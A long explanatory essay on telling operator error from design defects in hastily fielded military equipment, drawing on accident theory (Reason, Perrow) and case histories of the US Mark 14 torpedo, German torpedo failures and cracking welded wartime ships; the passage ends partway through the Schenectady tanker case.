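# Blaming operators for defects in rushed military equipment

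## Operator error, design defects and how they are told apart

Military equipment rushed into the field often fails there. Commanders and manufacturers have frequently blamed crews for using it wrongly, and in a number of cases engineers later found that the equipment was at fault. Telling operator error from a design defect depends on a few distinctions, which accident researchers worked out mostly by studying nuclear plants, ships and aircraft.

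In a hypothetical case, a gunner fires a shoulder-fired anti-tank launcher, in its first month of service, at a parked vehicle, and the rocket passes over it. The gunner may have aimed badly, the armourer may have let the sight work loose, or a factory worker may have fitted it a degree out of alignment. The design may specify a sight mount that bends in the cold, in which case every launcher shoots high in winter no matter who builds or fires it. A missing test may also have contributed to any of these problems. For example, perhaps nobody ever fired the launcher in cold weather.

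An operator is anyone who uses, maintains or assembles equipment that others designed, including gunners, armourers, factory workers and shipyard welders. An operator error is an operator's action or omission that departs from what they intended or what the job required, and that contributes to a failure. A design defect is a fault in the equipment as specified, present however well people build and use it. The bending mount is a design defect, whereas the crooked sight is a manufacturing defect because that launcher departs from its drawings.

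Many real cases fall between the two. Suppose the launcher has a range switch with two positions, near and far, that feel identical through a glove. The gunner leaves it on far and fires at a near target. He made an error, but it is a design-induced error, because the switch made it likely and the next gunner will probably make it too. The engineer Nancy Leveson holds that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, so reducing errors requires changing that environment. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same lesson to AI systems. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, retells Leveson's example of railway workers who coupled trains by hand, which killed about 16,000 of them and disabled 170,000 in seven years of the late nineteenth century. Railway managers blamed worker error until the government outlawed the practice.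 Some of those workers surely did put a hand in the wrong place, but carelessness is a poor explanation for about 186,000 deaths and disabling injuries.

Misattribution means blaming the operator for a failure when the evidence points mainly elsewhere or does not settle the cause. An investigator who blames the gunner for a miss only because the launcher showed no obvious fault has misattributed it, even if the gunner did aim badly, because the investigator had no evidence of bad aim.

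Investigators can tell these possibilities apart mainly by changing one factor at a time. If a launcher still shoots high when it is clamped to a bench and fired with a cord, the gunner's aim cannot be the whole explanation. If expert gunners miss as often as recruits do, more training will not help much. A fault in every launcher points to the design, a fault in one factory's output points to manufacture, and a fault in one company's launchers points to upkeep or training, or possibly to the weather where that company is stationed. These comparisons depend on tests under conditions close to actual use, with an independent measure of the result. Without that measure, the only record of where the rocket went may be the word of the gunner whose competence is in dispute.

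Masking and bad records can make it hard to tell operator error from design defects. Masking occurs when one defect hides another. If the launcher's fuse also fails on impact, nobody will notice while the sight sends every rocket over the target, and when engineers repair the sight, the weapon will seem to have developed a new fault. As for records, *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors that bad design induces, points out that when a device mishandles an operator's attempt to correct a mistake, its log can show the mishandled result as though the operator had ordered it.

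### Cause and blame

Accident reports often use the phrase "operator error" to answer two separate questions, what caused a failure and who deserves blame for it. The phrase describes a cause, but most readers take it to mean that the operator is to blame.

Causing a failure is different from deserving blame for it. A gunner who misses because he was never taught to use the range switch caused the miss but deserves little blame. If he was drunk, he deserves blame even if the bent mount would have spoiled the shot anyway. The same distinction applies to designers. One who specified the bad mount after ignoring a warning about the metal deserves more blame than one who chose it when nobody knew how the metal behaved.

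An operator can deserve blame even when the equipment is also faulty. A drunk gunner is still at fault for being drunk if his launcher has a bad switch. According to *No Blame No Gain?*, many writers on patient safety regard blaming individuals as unjustified, because individual errors rarely occur without some fault in the surrounding system. That conclusion is too broad, but a system fault can affect the things that blame depends on, such as whether the person could have known better and had any real control over the outcome. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame even though an automated system leaves them very little control.

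### Active failures and latent conditions

The most widely used way of describing how operators and designers both contribute to one accident comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), written after the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, distinguishes active failures from latent failures. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually made by people at the front line. Latent failures are decisions or actions, mostly by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, whose damage lies dormant, sometimes for years, until a local event sets it off. Reason later used the term "latent conditions", since the decision behind one need not have been a mistake.

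In the launcher example, the active failure was the gunner leaving the switch on "far", which sent the rocket over the target. This took about a second, but the latent conditions were older. A designer had made the two switch positions feel the same. The manual described the prototype, which had the switch on the other side. The training branch had cut the course from two weeks to two days to meet a shipping date, and the engineers who ran the acceptance trial had worked without gloves and already knew the switch well. None of these conditions had caused harm before the day of the shot. If the two-week course had been restored or the switch changed, the gunner would probably have hit the target.

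In Reason's account, each factor is necessary and none is sufficient alone, so the gunner and the switch can both be causes. The remedies are far from equal, though, because punishing the gunner deals with only one shot. Reason describes a general weakness such as poor training as a "type" that produces many different unsafe acts, most of them unpredictable, and he thinks it futile to address the acts one at a time.

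Reason backs this with figures from the nuclear industry. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, traced 180 significant events to 387 root causes. It classed 52 per cent as human performance problems, 33 per cent as design deficiencies and 7 per cent as manufacturing deficiencies. Reason says operators initiated only about 8 per cent of all the root causes. The largest share of the human performance problems, 43 per cent, consisted of deficient procedures or documentation, which people other than the operators had written.

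That last figure probably understates operator error. It matches the share for failure to follow procedures (16 per cent of the 52), so it seems to leave out the cases under lack of knowledge or training, though in some of those a person at the controls presumably did the wrong thing. Any count of root causes also depends on how far back the investigator is willing to go. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the model of accidents an investigator starts from shapes what the analysis finds. Its example from the 1930s is Heinrich's "domino" model, in which the second of five falling dominoes is "fault of the person". An investigator using that model would look for the gunner's fault and might never examine the switch.

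### Perrow's normal accidents

Reason's latent conditions can, at least in principle, be found before the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued in *Normal accidents*, first published in 1984, that in some systems nobody could have found the trouble in time.

Perrow starts from the fact that design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment all fail now and then. These failures are usually small, and a backup usually compensates, but trouble comes when several of them interact. He calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and the operators cannot see. One of his examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated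 and exploded. No designer had meant to connect a cargo tank to the engine room, and the crew, who had felt only a slight jolt, could not have known that the two were now connected. They turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil.

Perrow adds a second property, tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, nobody can pause them or isolate the failed part, and there is little slack in time or supplies. In a loosely coupled system, a surprise is a nuisance, since people can stop and think. A system that is both complex in Perrow's sense and tightly coupled will, in his view, sooner or later have a serious accident, caused by failures that interact faster than anyone can understand them. He calls this a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means that such accidents result from the nature of the system, however rarely they happen.

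During the critical period, operators do not know what is happening, so they act on the most sensible explanation available and may make matters worse. Saying afterwards that they should have done something else relies on knowledge that nobody had at the time.

Perrow's main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which he had already analysed two years after the event in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. In his account, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose coolant. The control room indicator showed the valve closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, but the operators could see pressure climbing in another vessel, the pressuriser. They feared, as did some of the manufacturer's own experts, that it would fill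 completely and be seriously damaged. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

The manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, said that the operators had failed to follow correct procedures. A presidential commission also found problems with design and training, but it named the operators' and supervisors' actions as the major cause and said they "should have known" they were losing coolant. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the nuclear regulator, concluded that the human errors came from inadequate equipment design, displays, procedures and training, and not from deficiencies in the operators themselves. None of the three disputed that the operators cut back the water, but the commission and the consultants differed over how far to trace the causes of that act. In saying that the operators and supervisors "should have known," the commission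 was assigning blame as well as identifying a cause.

Perrow also had a more general reason to think that investigators blame operators too often. People at work routinely depart from the rules, and nobody records it when the departure does no harm or even helps, but investigators record it as an error when an accident follows. The count of operator errors therefore comes from a skewed sample that includes only deviations that preceded a failure. Perrow adds that reviews generally cover the operators but not the system and its procedures. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, also makes investigators more likely to blame operators.

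Critics have mostly challenged the other half of Perrow's theory, its account of causes. Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too loose to show which ones. Perrow concedes much of this. He calls system accidents "uncommon, even rare" and classes several famous disasters, including the Santa Barbara oil spill and the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy, as component failure accidents, meaning that poor design, faulty equipment or an operator's failure is enough to explain them.

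Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, raised the question even about Perrow's main case, and facts in Perrow's own article give it some force. The same kind of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same stuck-valve problem and cut back the water in the same way, but their reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. The memo circulated within the company for more than a year and went out only after Three Mile Island, which looks a good deal like a management failure.

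Perrow answers that the industry was sending its regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and the memo stood out only afterwards. Some of the company's experts sincerely thought its advice was dangerous, and the new instructions did prove dangerous at another plant some months later. This is a fair defence of the individuals, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the accident was inevitable, because an indicator showing the valve's real position would have spared the operators one false reading at the start.

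In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents. But they find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is adding backups, which add complexity. Designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong one. One of Perrow's military examples seems to support them. At NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, a faulty 46-cent chip changed a zero to a 2 in a routine test message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, so command posts saw what looked like incoming missiles. Headquarters staff had no screen showing what they were sending out, so they could not see the interaction, as Perrow's theory predicts. The repair was a new message format and some monitors.

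Torpedoes, rifles and welded hulls are mostly simpler than the systems Perrow had in mind. When they fail in large numbers, the reason tends to be an ordinary defect, or a few at once, that a realistic test could have caught. Aircraft come closer to his systems, though a badly placed lever is also a simple defect. His account of causes therefore explains little about equipment of this kind. His account of blame explains much more, because the record of operators' deviations is skewed even when the equipment is simple. If a rifleman skips a cleaning and has no stoppage, nobody records the lapse.

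### How haste produces defects

Rushed programmes usually cut back on testing first. Testing comes near the end, so every earlier delay leaves less time for it, and realistic tests use weapons, ranges and trained crews that the forces want elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues cite an account of similar pressure in the American space shuttle programme, in which NASA needed flights to justify its budget, so it sped up the launch schedule and left less time for required maintenance and testing.

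Rushed equipment also often goes to people who have barely learned to use it. Because new recruits and new weapons arrive together, real operator errors rise in the same months that design defects begin to show, and a commander who blames the misses on inexperienced gunners is partly right. Separating the two causes then requires a controlled trial, which the schedule has left no time for.

Defects can also come from changes made during production. Suppose the launcher's maker runs short of one propellant and switches to another that burns a little faster. The new propellant may be good, but the designers calibrated the sight for the old one. The launcher in the field now differs slightly from the one that passed its trials, and the manual may describe neither. Crews with a mixture of old and new stock will send in reports that seem to contradict each other, which makes the crews look unreliable.

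Officials responsible for the schedule are behind all of this. Reason gives two reasons why organisations tend to favour production over safety when the two compete. Money spent on production has a fairly certain result, and the feedback is quick and clear. Money spent on safety mostly prevents events, so its results are harder to see. An official can count the launchers shipped each week but not the misses that a winter trial would have prevented. If the same official also handles complaints from the field, he need only issue a circular on correct use after a finding of operator error, while a finding of design defect may stop the production line.

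Time pressure also acts directly on operators. The captain of the Torrey Canyon, a tanker bound for Wales, took a shorter passage through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing the high tide would have delayed him five days. Fishing boats held up his turn, he had left the helm on automatic, and the ship struck rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. The captain clearly made errors, but Perrow observes that the pressure to arrive had already removed the slack that might have let him recover from them, which in his terms made the system more tightly coupled.

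Haste can still be justified, because in a war a flawed launcher this year may save more lives than a good one in three years. Reason thinks even well-run organisations inevitably make mistaken decisions, and that the practical problem is to detect the consequences and recover from them. Gunners are best placed to notice the effects of the bending sight mount, but their reports are only useful if somebody treats a miss as possible evidence of a defect in the launcher.

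## The Mark 14 torpedo and the submarine crews, 1941 to 1943

American submarines went to war against Japan in December 1941 with a torpedo that ran too deep, sometimes exploded before it reached the target and often failed to explode when it hit. The crews reported these problems, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which designed and supplied torpedoes, at first blamed the crews for most of the failures. The Navy took about 21 months to find and correct the defects.

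The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the Mark 14 torpedo between the wars, without hurry but with little money. Frederick Milford, in a technical history for the Naval Submarine League, values a torpedo of the time at about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter plane without its engine, and few officers would risk destroying one in a test. The Navy had also learned little from combat. In *Torpedoes First in Anger*, Milford counts only 11 torpedoes that it appears to have fired at an enemy between 1890 and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

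The rush began as war approached, when Newport's slow, largely manual production left the Navy short of torpedoes. According to David Matthews's *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (2011), commanders told submarine captains to rely only on the torpedo's magnetic exploder, hoping that each shot would sink a ship. The crews therefore depended on a device that had sunk only one target, an old submarine in 1926.

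### How the torpedo held its depth and exploded

A submarine pushed the Mark 14 out of its tube with compressed air. A steam turbine then drove it at 46 knots for up to 4,500 yards, or at 31.5 knots for twice that distance, though captains seldom chose the slow setting early in the war. A gyroscope kept it on course. A hydrostat, a device that responds to water pressure, controlled its depth. Pressure rises steadily with depth, so the gear tilted the horizontal rudders to make the torpedo dive if the pressure was lower than it should have been at the depth the crew had set, and to make it climb if the pressure was higher.

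The warhead held about a quarter of a ton of explosive, and the Mark 6 exploder could set it off either on impact or magnetically. When the torpedo struck a hull, the shock dislodged a ring, which released a spring-driven firing pin. The magnetic trigger relied on the way a steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed beneath the keel, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil, which released the same firing pin. The Bureau wanted explosions under the keel because warships carried their armour and other protection on the sides.

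### Running deep

The depth gear measured pressure in the wrong place. Water pressure on the skin of a moving torpedo varies with how fast the water flows past each point. Newport had moved the gear from the front of the torpedo towards the tapering tail, where the flow lowers the pressure below that of still water at the same depth. The gear therefore registered a shallower depth than the true depth, and the rudders took the torpedo down until the reading matched the setting.

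This error grows with the square of the speed. According to Milford, the full pressure of the oncoming water at the nose is equal to 39 feet of depth at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. At 45 knots, a sensor placed where the pressure is too low by just a tenth of that amount would make the torpedo run nearly nine feet too deep.

The warhead's increasing weight made the problem worse. Asked for more destructive power, the Bureau enlarged the explosive charge in steps from 507 to 668 pounds. For test shots, Newport fitted a liquid-filled exercise head, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and a boat could collect it. The exercise head had once weighed about the same as the warhead, but as the warhead grew heavier, Newport was testing a lighter torpedo than the one crews would fire.

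Newport checked the depth of its torpedoes with an instrument called the depth and roll recorder. Like the torpedo's depth control, the recorder worked by measuring pressure, and Newport had placed it in the test head where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount. A torpedo set for 10 feet and running at 20 could therefore be recorded as running perfectly at 10. Checking the recorder in still water did not reveal the error, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving.

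Newport sometimes took a more independent measurement by firing torpedoes through nets and looking for the holes. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, this was laborious and not very accurate, because nets drift in even the slightest current. When the nets and the recorder disagreed, the staff discounted the net results. Fleet exercises could not expose the fault either, because crews always set practice torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went.

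A 1938 exercise off Coronado, California, should have alarmed the Bureau. A destroyer command found that half its torpedoes did not work properly, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate found signs of poor maintenance or rough handling, and gave them more weight than the mud. His explanation was possible, because bad upkeep can make a torpedo run deep. He could have tested it by having well-maintained torpedoes fired through a net. Instead, the Bureau went on trusting Newport's procedures for another three years.

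In October 1941 Newport ran tests that seemed to show the Mark 14 running four feet deeper than set, but nobody told the submarine commands. On 5 January 1942 the Bureau did warn them of a four-foot error in the Mark 10, a torpedo in service since 1915.

Later that month, after many complaints, the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor under a torpedo specialist, Lieutenant Commander Walker. Matthews quotes a submarine staff officer's account of the visit, taken from the historian Clay Blair. During a drill, Walker turned a gyroscope the wrong way round and told the officer to lock it in place, but the officer noticed the error and corrected it. According to the officer, Walker pointed out no fault in the crews' procedures. Yet Walker's report blamed the crews for all the torpedo problems, and the Bureau repeated that the Mark 14 ran at its set depth. The officer was hardly a neutral witness,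 but the Bureau's statement contradicted what Newport had found three months before.

Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, then ordered new tests, which confirmed the four-foot error, and the Bureau notified the whole submarine force at the end of April. Newport and the Bureau apparently attributed the error to the light test heads, which were part of the cause. This partly correct explanation may have discouraged them from looking for other causes.

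Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, decided to measure the torpedoes' running depth himself. On 20 June 1942, near Albany, the submarine Skipjack fired torpedoes at a large fishing net from 850 yards. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* gives the results of three shots, with torpedoes that the crew had carefully weighted to match live ones. The crew set two to run at 10 feet, but they tore through the net at 25 and 18 feet. A third, set at zero, went through at 11. On average, the three ran just over 11 feet too deep.

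The Bureau objected that the torpedoes had the wrong trim, meaning their weight was badly balanced. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* recounts that Lockwood altered the exercise heads to address this, repeated the firings and again found the torpedoes running deep. Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's commander in chief, then told the Bureau to run its own tests, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that submarines had already used more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, by the time of Lockwood's firings. Crews could correct for the error immediately by choosing a shallower setting. The Navy later moved the pressure sensor to the flooded middle of the torpedo, where the water was nearly still.

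### The magnetic exploder

Deep running had hidden the faults of the magnetic exploder, which could not be expected to work too far below a ship. The exploder had also partly hidden the deep running, because some torpedoes aimed at a ship's side went underneath by mistake and exploded there anyway, making the attack look like a success. The Bureau added to the confusion early in 1942 by suggesting that crews set torpedoes to run 10 feet below the keel. Because of the depth error, which was still unknown, they ran about 20 feet below it.

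When crews began to correct for depth in August 1942, more torpedoes exploded early. The torpedoes now ran close enough to the surface to enter a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, and a poorly adjusted exploder could fire as much as 50 feet short of the ship.

Latitude was a large part of the problem. The earth's magnetic field is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. The Mark 6 exploder responded to how fast the horizontal part of the field changed as the torpedo approached a ship. Where the field is steep, as at Newport, the horizontal part changes fast, and fastest almost directly under the keel. Nearer the equator, where American submarines did much of their fighting, the greatest change is weaker and further from the keel, so an exploder that worked well at Newport could fire in the wrong place or not at all.

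The Bureau had hardly tested the device against real ships. *Torpedoes* describes one live firing in May 1926, which sank a submarine hulk. *A New Perspective*, a partial defence of the Bureau published by the Naval Submarine League, describes two live shots that year, one of which passed under the hulk without exploding. The sources agree that nobody fired another live shot at a target before the war. Newport kept testing in other ways, mostly at one magnetic latitude, and in 1939 reported premature explosions it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate.

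Secrecy kept the exploder away from the people who might have found its faults. Until 1941 Newport issued a dummy version without the magnetic part, and the fleet did not know that the real one existed, although Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders before the war. The crews therefore went to war barely familiar with a complicated device that needed constant attention. Some of them probably did adjust it badly, but its design at least partly caused those errors.

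By late 1942 the submariners and the Bureau were arguing over how often torpedoes exploded early. The submariners said about 10 per cent of shots did, and the Bureau, working from combat reports, said no more than 2 per cent. The Bureau told Newport to redesign the exploder's power supply, sent out instructions for different latitudes, and proposed that the exploder arm after 700 yards instead of 450. King and Lockwood rejected the longer distance and asked for a simpler exploder. Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, also had evidence that did not depend on his captains. Cox reports that decoded Japanese radio messages described torpedoes exploding early.

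Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, then ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic trigger. *Torpedoes* dates the order to 24 July 1943 and places an important attack by the submarine Tinosa on the same day. Milford, Cox and the U.S. Naval Institute all give 24 June. So does a chronology in another article for the Naval Submarine League, which adds that the Bureau asked Nimitz the next day why he had done it. June is almost certainly right, so the order did not coincide with Tinosa's attack.

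Submarines in the Southwest Pacific kept the magnetic trigger for several more months. Their commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, had led its development as a young officer. *Torpedoes* says he was not satisfied with it but feared that nobody would improve it during the war if he gave it up as well. Accounts of when he relented range from December 1943 to the spring of 1944.

### What the Bureau's figures could show

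The Bureau had a statistical case for blaming the crews. *Torpedoes* cites a mid-1943 report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor that listed only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, along with over 600 hits, a record no other navy could claim. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others in the same theatre with the same equipment reported less than 10 per cent. A study of combat reports also showed that crews had made 40 per cent of all attacks at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when they could not judge a ship's course and speed precisely.

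Human error surely explained many of the misses, since a defect that all the torpedoes shared cannot easily explain why one captain hit six times as often as another. But that ratio does not show whether the torpedo was also defective, because it would be the same either way. Suppose that one captain aims 90 per cent of his shots correctly and another 15 per cent, and that a third of all well-aimed torpedoes fail. The captains then hit with 60 and 10 per cent of their shots. With a perfect torpedo they would hit with 90 and 15 per cent, which is still a ratio of six to one.

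Captains also used the torpedo differently. Cox writes that some disconnected the magnetic trigger without permission, and that many set the running depth to zero once they knew the torpedo ran too deep. A captain might therefore have scored well because he ignored the Bureau's instructions.

The nine failures in 1,800 shots are weaker evidence than they look, because the figure includes only failures that a crew recognised and reported. About 1,200 of the shots were neither hits nor listed failures. Most of these may have been real misses, but a torpedo that struck a hull at night without exploding could easily have been counted among them. The magnetic trigger was also still connected for most of that period, so crews had put less demand on the contact exploder than they did later.

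The count of hits was also unreliable. Through a periscope, a premature explosion could look like a hit, so neither side could prove its figure for premature explosions. Darkness made it hard for crews both to aim and to see the results of their shots, so the night attacks cast as much doubt on the reported successes as on the crews' marksmanship. *Torpedoes* itself concedes that the mid-1943 report was inaccurate, but fairly points out that the fleet compiled it and sent it to the Bureau. Pooling reports from many crews can help separate bad aim from a bad weapon, but only if the crews can tell which of the two they have seen.

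Fear of blame made the records less accurate. According to Cox, some captains who had secretly disconnected the magnetic trigger exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. They had some reason to be afraid. In December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets, the last four from an almost perfect position, and hit nothing. Her captain had the magnetic trigger disconnected on that patrol, and Milford says he got into "considerable difficulty" for it.

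The Navy relieved a number of captains of command because it judged them incompetent or not aggressive enough. Cox, who was director of the Navy's historical service, thinks this judgement was right in some cases, though faulty torpedoes had certainly not helped these men. They did not get their commands back after the admission of August 1942. *A New Perspective*, though sympathetic to the Bureau, suggests that the Navy could and perhaps should amend their records.

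A feeling spread among some captains that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". *Torpedoes* reports the phrase as wardroom talk and calls the captains' attitude only partly justified. The phrase is better evidence of what submariners believed about the Bureau than of what any Bureau officer said.

The naval historian Anthony Newpower, who wrote a book about the torpedo failures, argues that the Bureau acknowledged problems from early in the war and worked on them, but that its procedures and tunnel vision kept it from seeing that the weapon as a whole was grossly defective. He is right that the Bureau was active. It ran depth tests in early 1942, began to redesign the exploder that year, and recommended a stronger firing spring before the year was over. It was slow mainly when the evidence came from outside the Bureau. A crew's complaint led to an inspection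 of the crew, and Lockwood's net firings led to a dispute about trim. Milford credits the Bureau with acting promptly once it accepted a fault, but thinks the scandal was its refusal to check the complaints quickly.

### Tinosa and the contact exploder

With the magnetic trigger disconnected, every torpedo had to explode on contact, and crews began to report many more duds. Newport had tested the contact mechanism mainly at lower speeds. The firing pin moved vertically between guide pins, at right angles to the torpedo's travel. When the torpedo hit a ship and stopped abruptly, the firing pin assembly pressed forward against its guides, and the spring had to drive it upwards against that friction. A hard enough impact bent the guides, so that the pin struck the percussion cap weakly or missed it.

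Milford notes that the same mechanism had worked well in the Mark 13, an aircraft torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots. For a given stopping distance, a torpedo's deceleration rises with the square of its speed, so the force on the firing pin was about 1.9 times as great, or (46.3/33.5)². Glancing hits produced less force, so the exploder worked more often. It was most likely to fail on a hit at 90 degrees, which every captain had learned to aim for.

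An attack by the submarine Tinosa on 24 July 1943 brought this into the open. Under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, she found the tanker Tonan Maru No. 3, a ship of over 19,000 tons, on her way to the Japanese base at Truk. Two torpedoes from Daspit's opening salvo exploded, and the tanker stopped and began to settle by the stern. He moved in and fired one torpedo at a time. In his patrol report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, he noted after each shot that it had hit and had no apparent effect. The eleventh struck near the stern, turned right and jumped clear of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote. He fired 15 in all and kept his last one for the base to examine.

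Sources differ on the number of hits and duds. *Torpedoes* reports 12 claimed hits, without giving the exact number that exploded. *Allied Warships*, an online record of naval actions, lists 10 hits and 8 duds. The museum's shot-by-shot account includes nine duds. The true number of duds is probably between eight and ten, and the difference hardly matters, because the tanker survived and Daspit could not have missed by misjudging the course or speed of a stationary ship. His crew could also see the splashes and hear the torpedoes strike.

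Poor maintenance remained a possible explanation until specialists at Pearl Harbor examined the torpedo he had saved and found it in good condition. Soon afterward, the submarine Haddock damaged another tanker with two hits and then fired 11 torpedoes at it, none of which exploded.

Lockwood had live torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. Matthews dates the test to 31 August. Matthews and the Submarine Force Museum report three shots, while the Naval Submarine League's chronology lists two, but all three sources report one dud. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead. Specialists took it apart and found that the firing pin had released but had not struck the cap hard enough.

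To repeat the result under controlled conditions, they fitted exploders to 10 dummy warheads and dropped them onto a steel plate. Seven failed to fire. The League's chronology gives the height of the drop as 90 feet, but *Torpedoes* gives 900. Ignoring air resistance, a body that falls 90 feet lands at √(2 × 32.2 × 90), or about 76 feet per second, which is 45 knots and almost exactly the speed of the torpedo. From 900 feet it would land at about 143 knots, so the official figure of 900 feet is almost certainly a misprint. Operator error could not explain the failures in the drop test, since nobody aimed or steered the warheads.

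At about the same time, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and reached the same conclusion. Engineers at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing pins, which pressed less on the guides, and the Bureau adopted them with a stronger spring. On 30 September 1943 the submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 torpedoes that all had the new pins.

By then Blandy had rebuked his own organisation in a mid-1943 directive to Newport. He wrote that the station's failure to test the design properly "shows a lack of practical appreciation of the problems involved" and reflected discredit on both the station and the Bureau. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device in future until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

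### The German torpedoes

The German Navy had similar problems in 1939 and 1940 with a torpedo its engineers had designed independently. Milford lists defective depth control, a magnetic exploder that nobody had properly tested, and a contact exploder that failed at some striking angles. According to another article for the Naval Submarine League, the Germans had run a couple of live tests of the magnetic exploder, all unsuccessful, then corrected the faults they revealed and issued it.

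The Torpedo Directorate, which was responsible for design, also first responded to complaints by questioning whether U-boat captains were accurately estimating the figures they used to adjust the exploder, writes Thomas Sanger. In October 1939 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, told his captains to use only the contact setting. He lifted the ban on the magnetic setting when the Directorate announced a correction, but misfires increased almost at once and he imposed it again. Nickolay Nedelchev, in *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis*, warns against blaming the magnetic exploder for everything, and contact shots were indeed failing as well by April 1940.

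During the invasion of Norway that month, the submarine U 47 attacked anchored transports twice, and eight torpedoes failed. In his war log, which the U-boat Archive publishes as *F.d.U./B.d.U.'s War Log*, Dönitz called U 47's captain his best commander and blamed the torpedoes for the lack of success. He telephoned the commander in chief for help and asked the head of the Torpedo Inspectorate to see him the next day. Poor skill was an unlikely explanation if even his best captain failed. Similarly, Dudley Morton, one of the most successful American captains, came back from a patrol in May 1943 empty-handed because of faulty torpedoes, according to Cox.

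Newpower calculates that the Germans corrected their defects in six months and the Americans in 22. This comparison is evidence against *Damn the torpedoes*, a Montana State University thesis that draws on Charles Perrow, among others, to argue that the American denial was inevitable for almost two years. Initial denial may well be hard to avoid, since both navies began with it, but how long it lasted seems to have depended on who took up the crews' case and how soon. Dönitz, who commanded the whole U-boat force, took his captains' side within weeks of the outbreak of war. Rear Admiral Robert English, the submarine commander at Pearl Harbor for much of 1942, sided with the Bureau.

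The German Navy also punished officials. According to Milford, its commander in chief, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, had four senior officers court-martialled, and the court found them guilty. *HMS Glorious sinking*, an article on the popular history site Weapons and Warfare, mentions three, including Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, the long-time head of the torpedo testing institute. It also says the chief of the Torpedo Inspectorate twice warned Raeder and his staff before the war that the torpedoes were defective, but they ignored him. The site is not a strong source for so serious a claim. If the claim is true, Raeder knew of the defects and left the torpedoes in service, then put on trial the men who had tested them badly.

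## Cracked welded ships and the welders who built them

The submarine crews were mostly right about their torpedoes. The welders who built American merchant ships in the same years are harder to defend, because some welded badly and bad welds started fractures. But the official inquiry concluded in 1946 that perfect workmanship would have done little to prevent more than half of the fractures.

The United States had let its shipbuilding run down before the war. According to a UNC Charlotte engineering case study, American yards built 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1937 and 5,777 between 1939 and 1945. They worked mostly from a few standard designs, including the Liberty ship, a slow cargo carrier, and the T2 tanker. They saved time and weight by welding steel plates edge to edge instead of overlapping and riveting them. The first Liberty ship took 244 days to build, and the average was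 about 42 days by 1944, according to *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), by Harry Truman's Senate committee. The Liberty design came from an old British steamer with a riveted hull. The steel mills supplied the kind of plate they had always made for riveted ships, because nobody had time for long research into a better one.

### The Schenectady

On the night of 16 January 1943, the T2 tanker Schenectady cracked almost in two at a dock in Portland, Oregon, in the new yard where the industrialist Henry Kaiser's company had built her. She was the yard's first ship and had finished her sea trials a few days earlier. Her deck and sides cracked through just behind the bridge, with a noise that people heard a mile away, and only the bottom plates held. The middle of the ship rose out of the water, and the bow and stern settled into the river mud.

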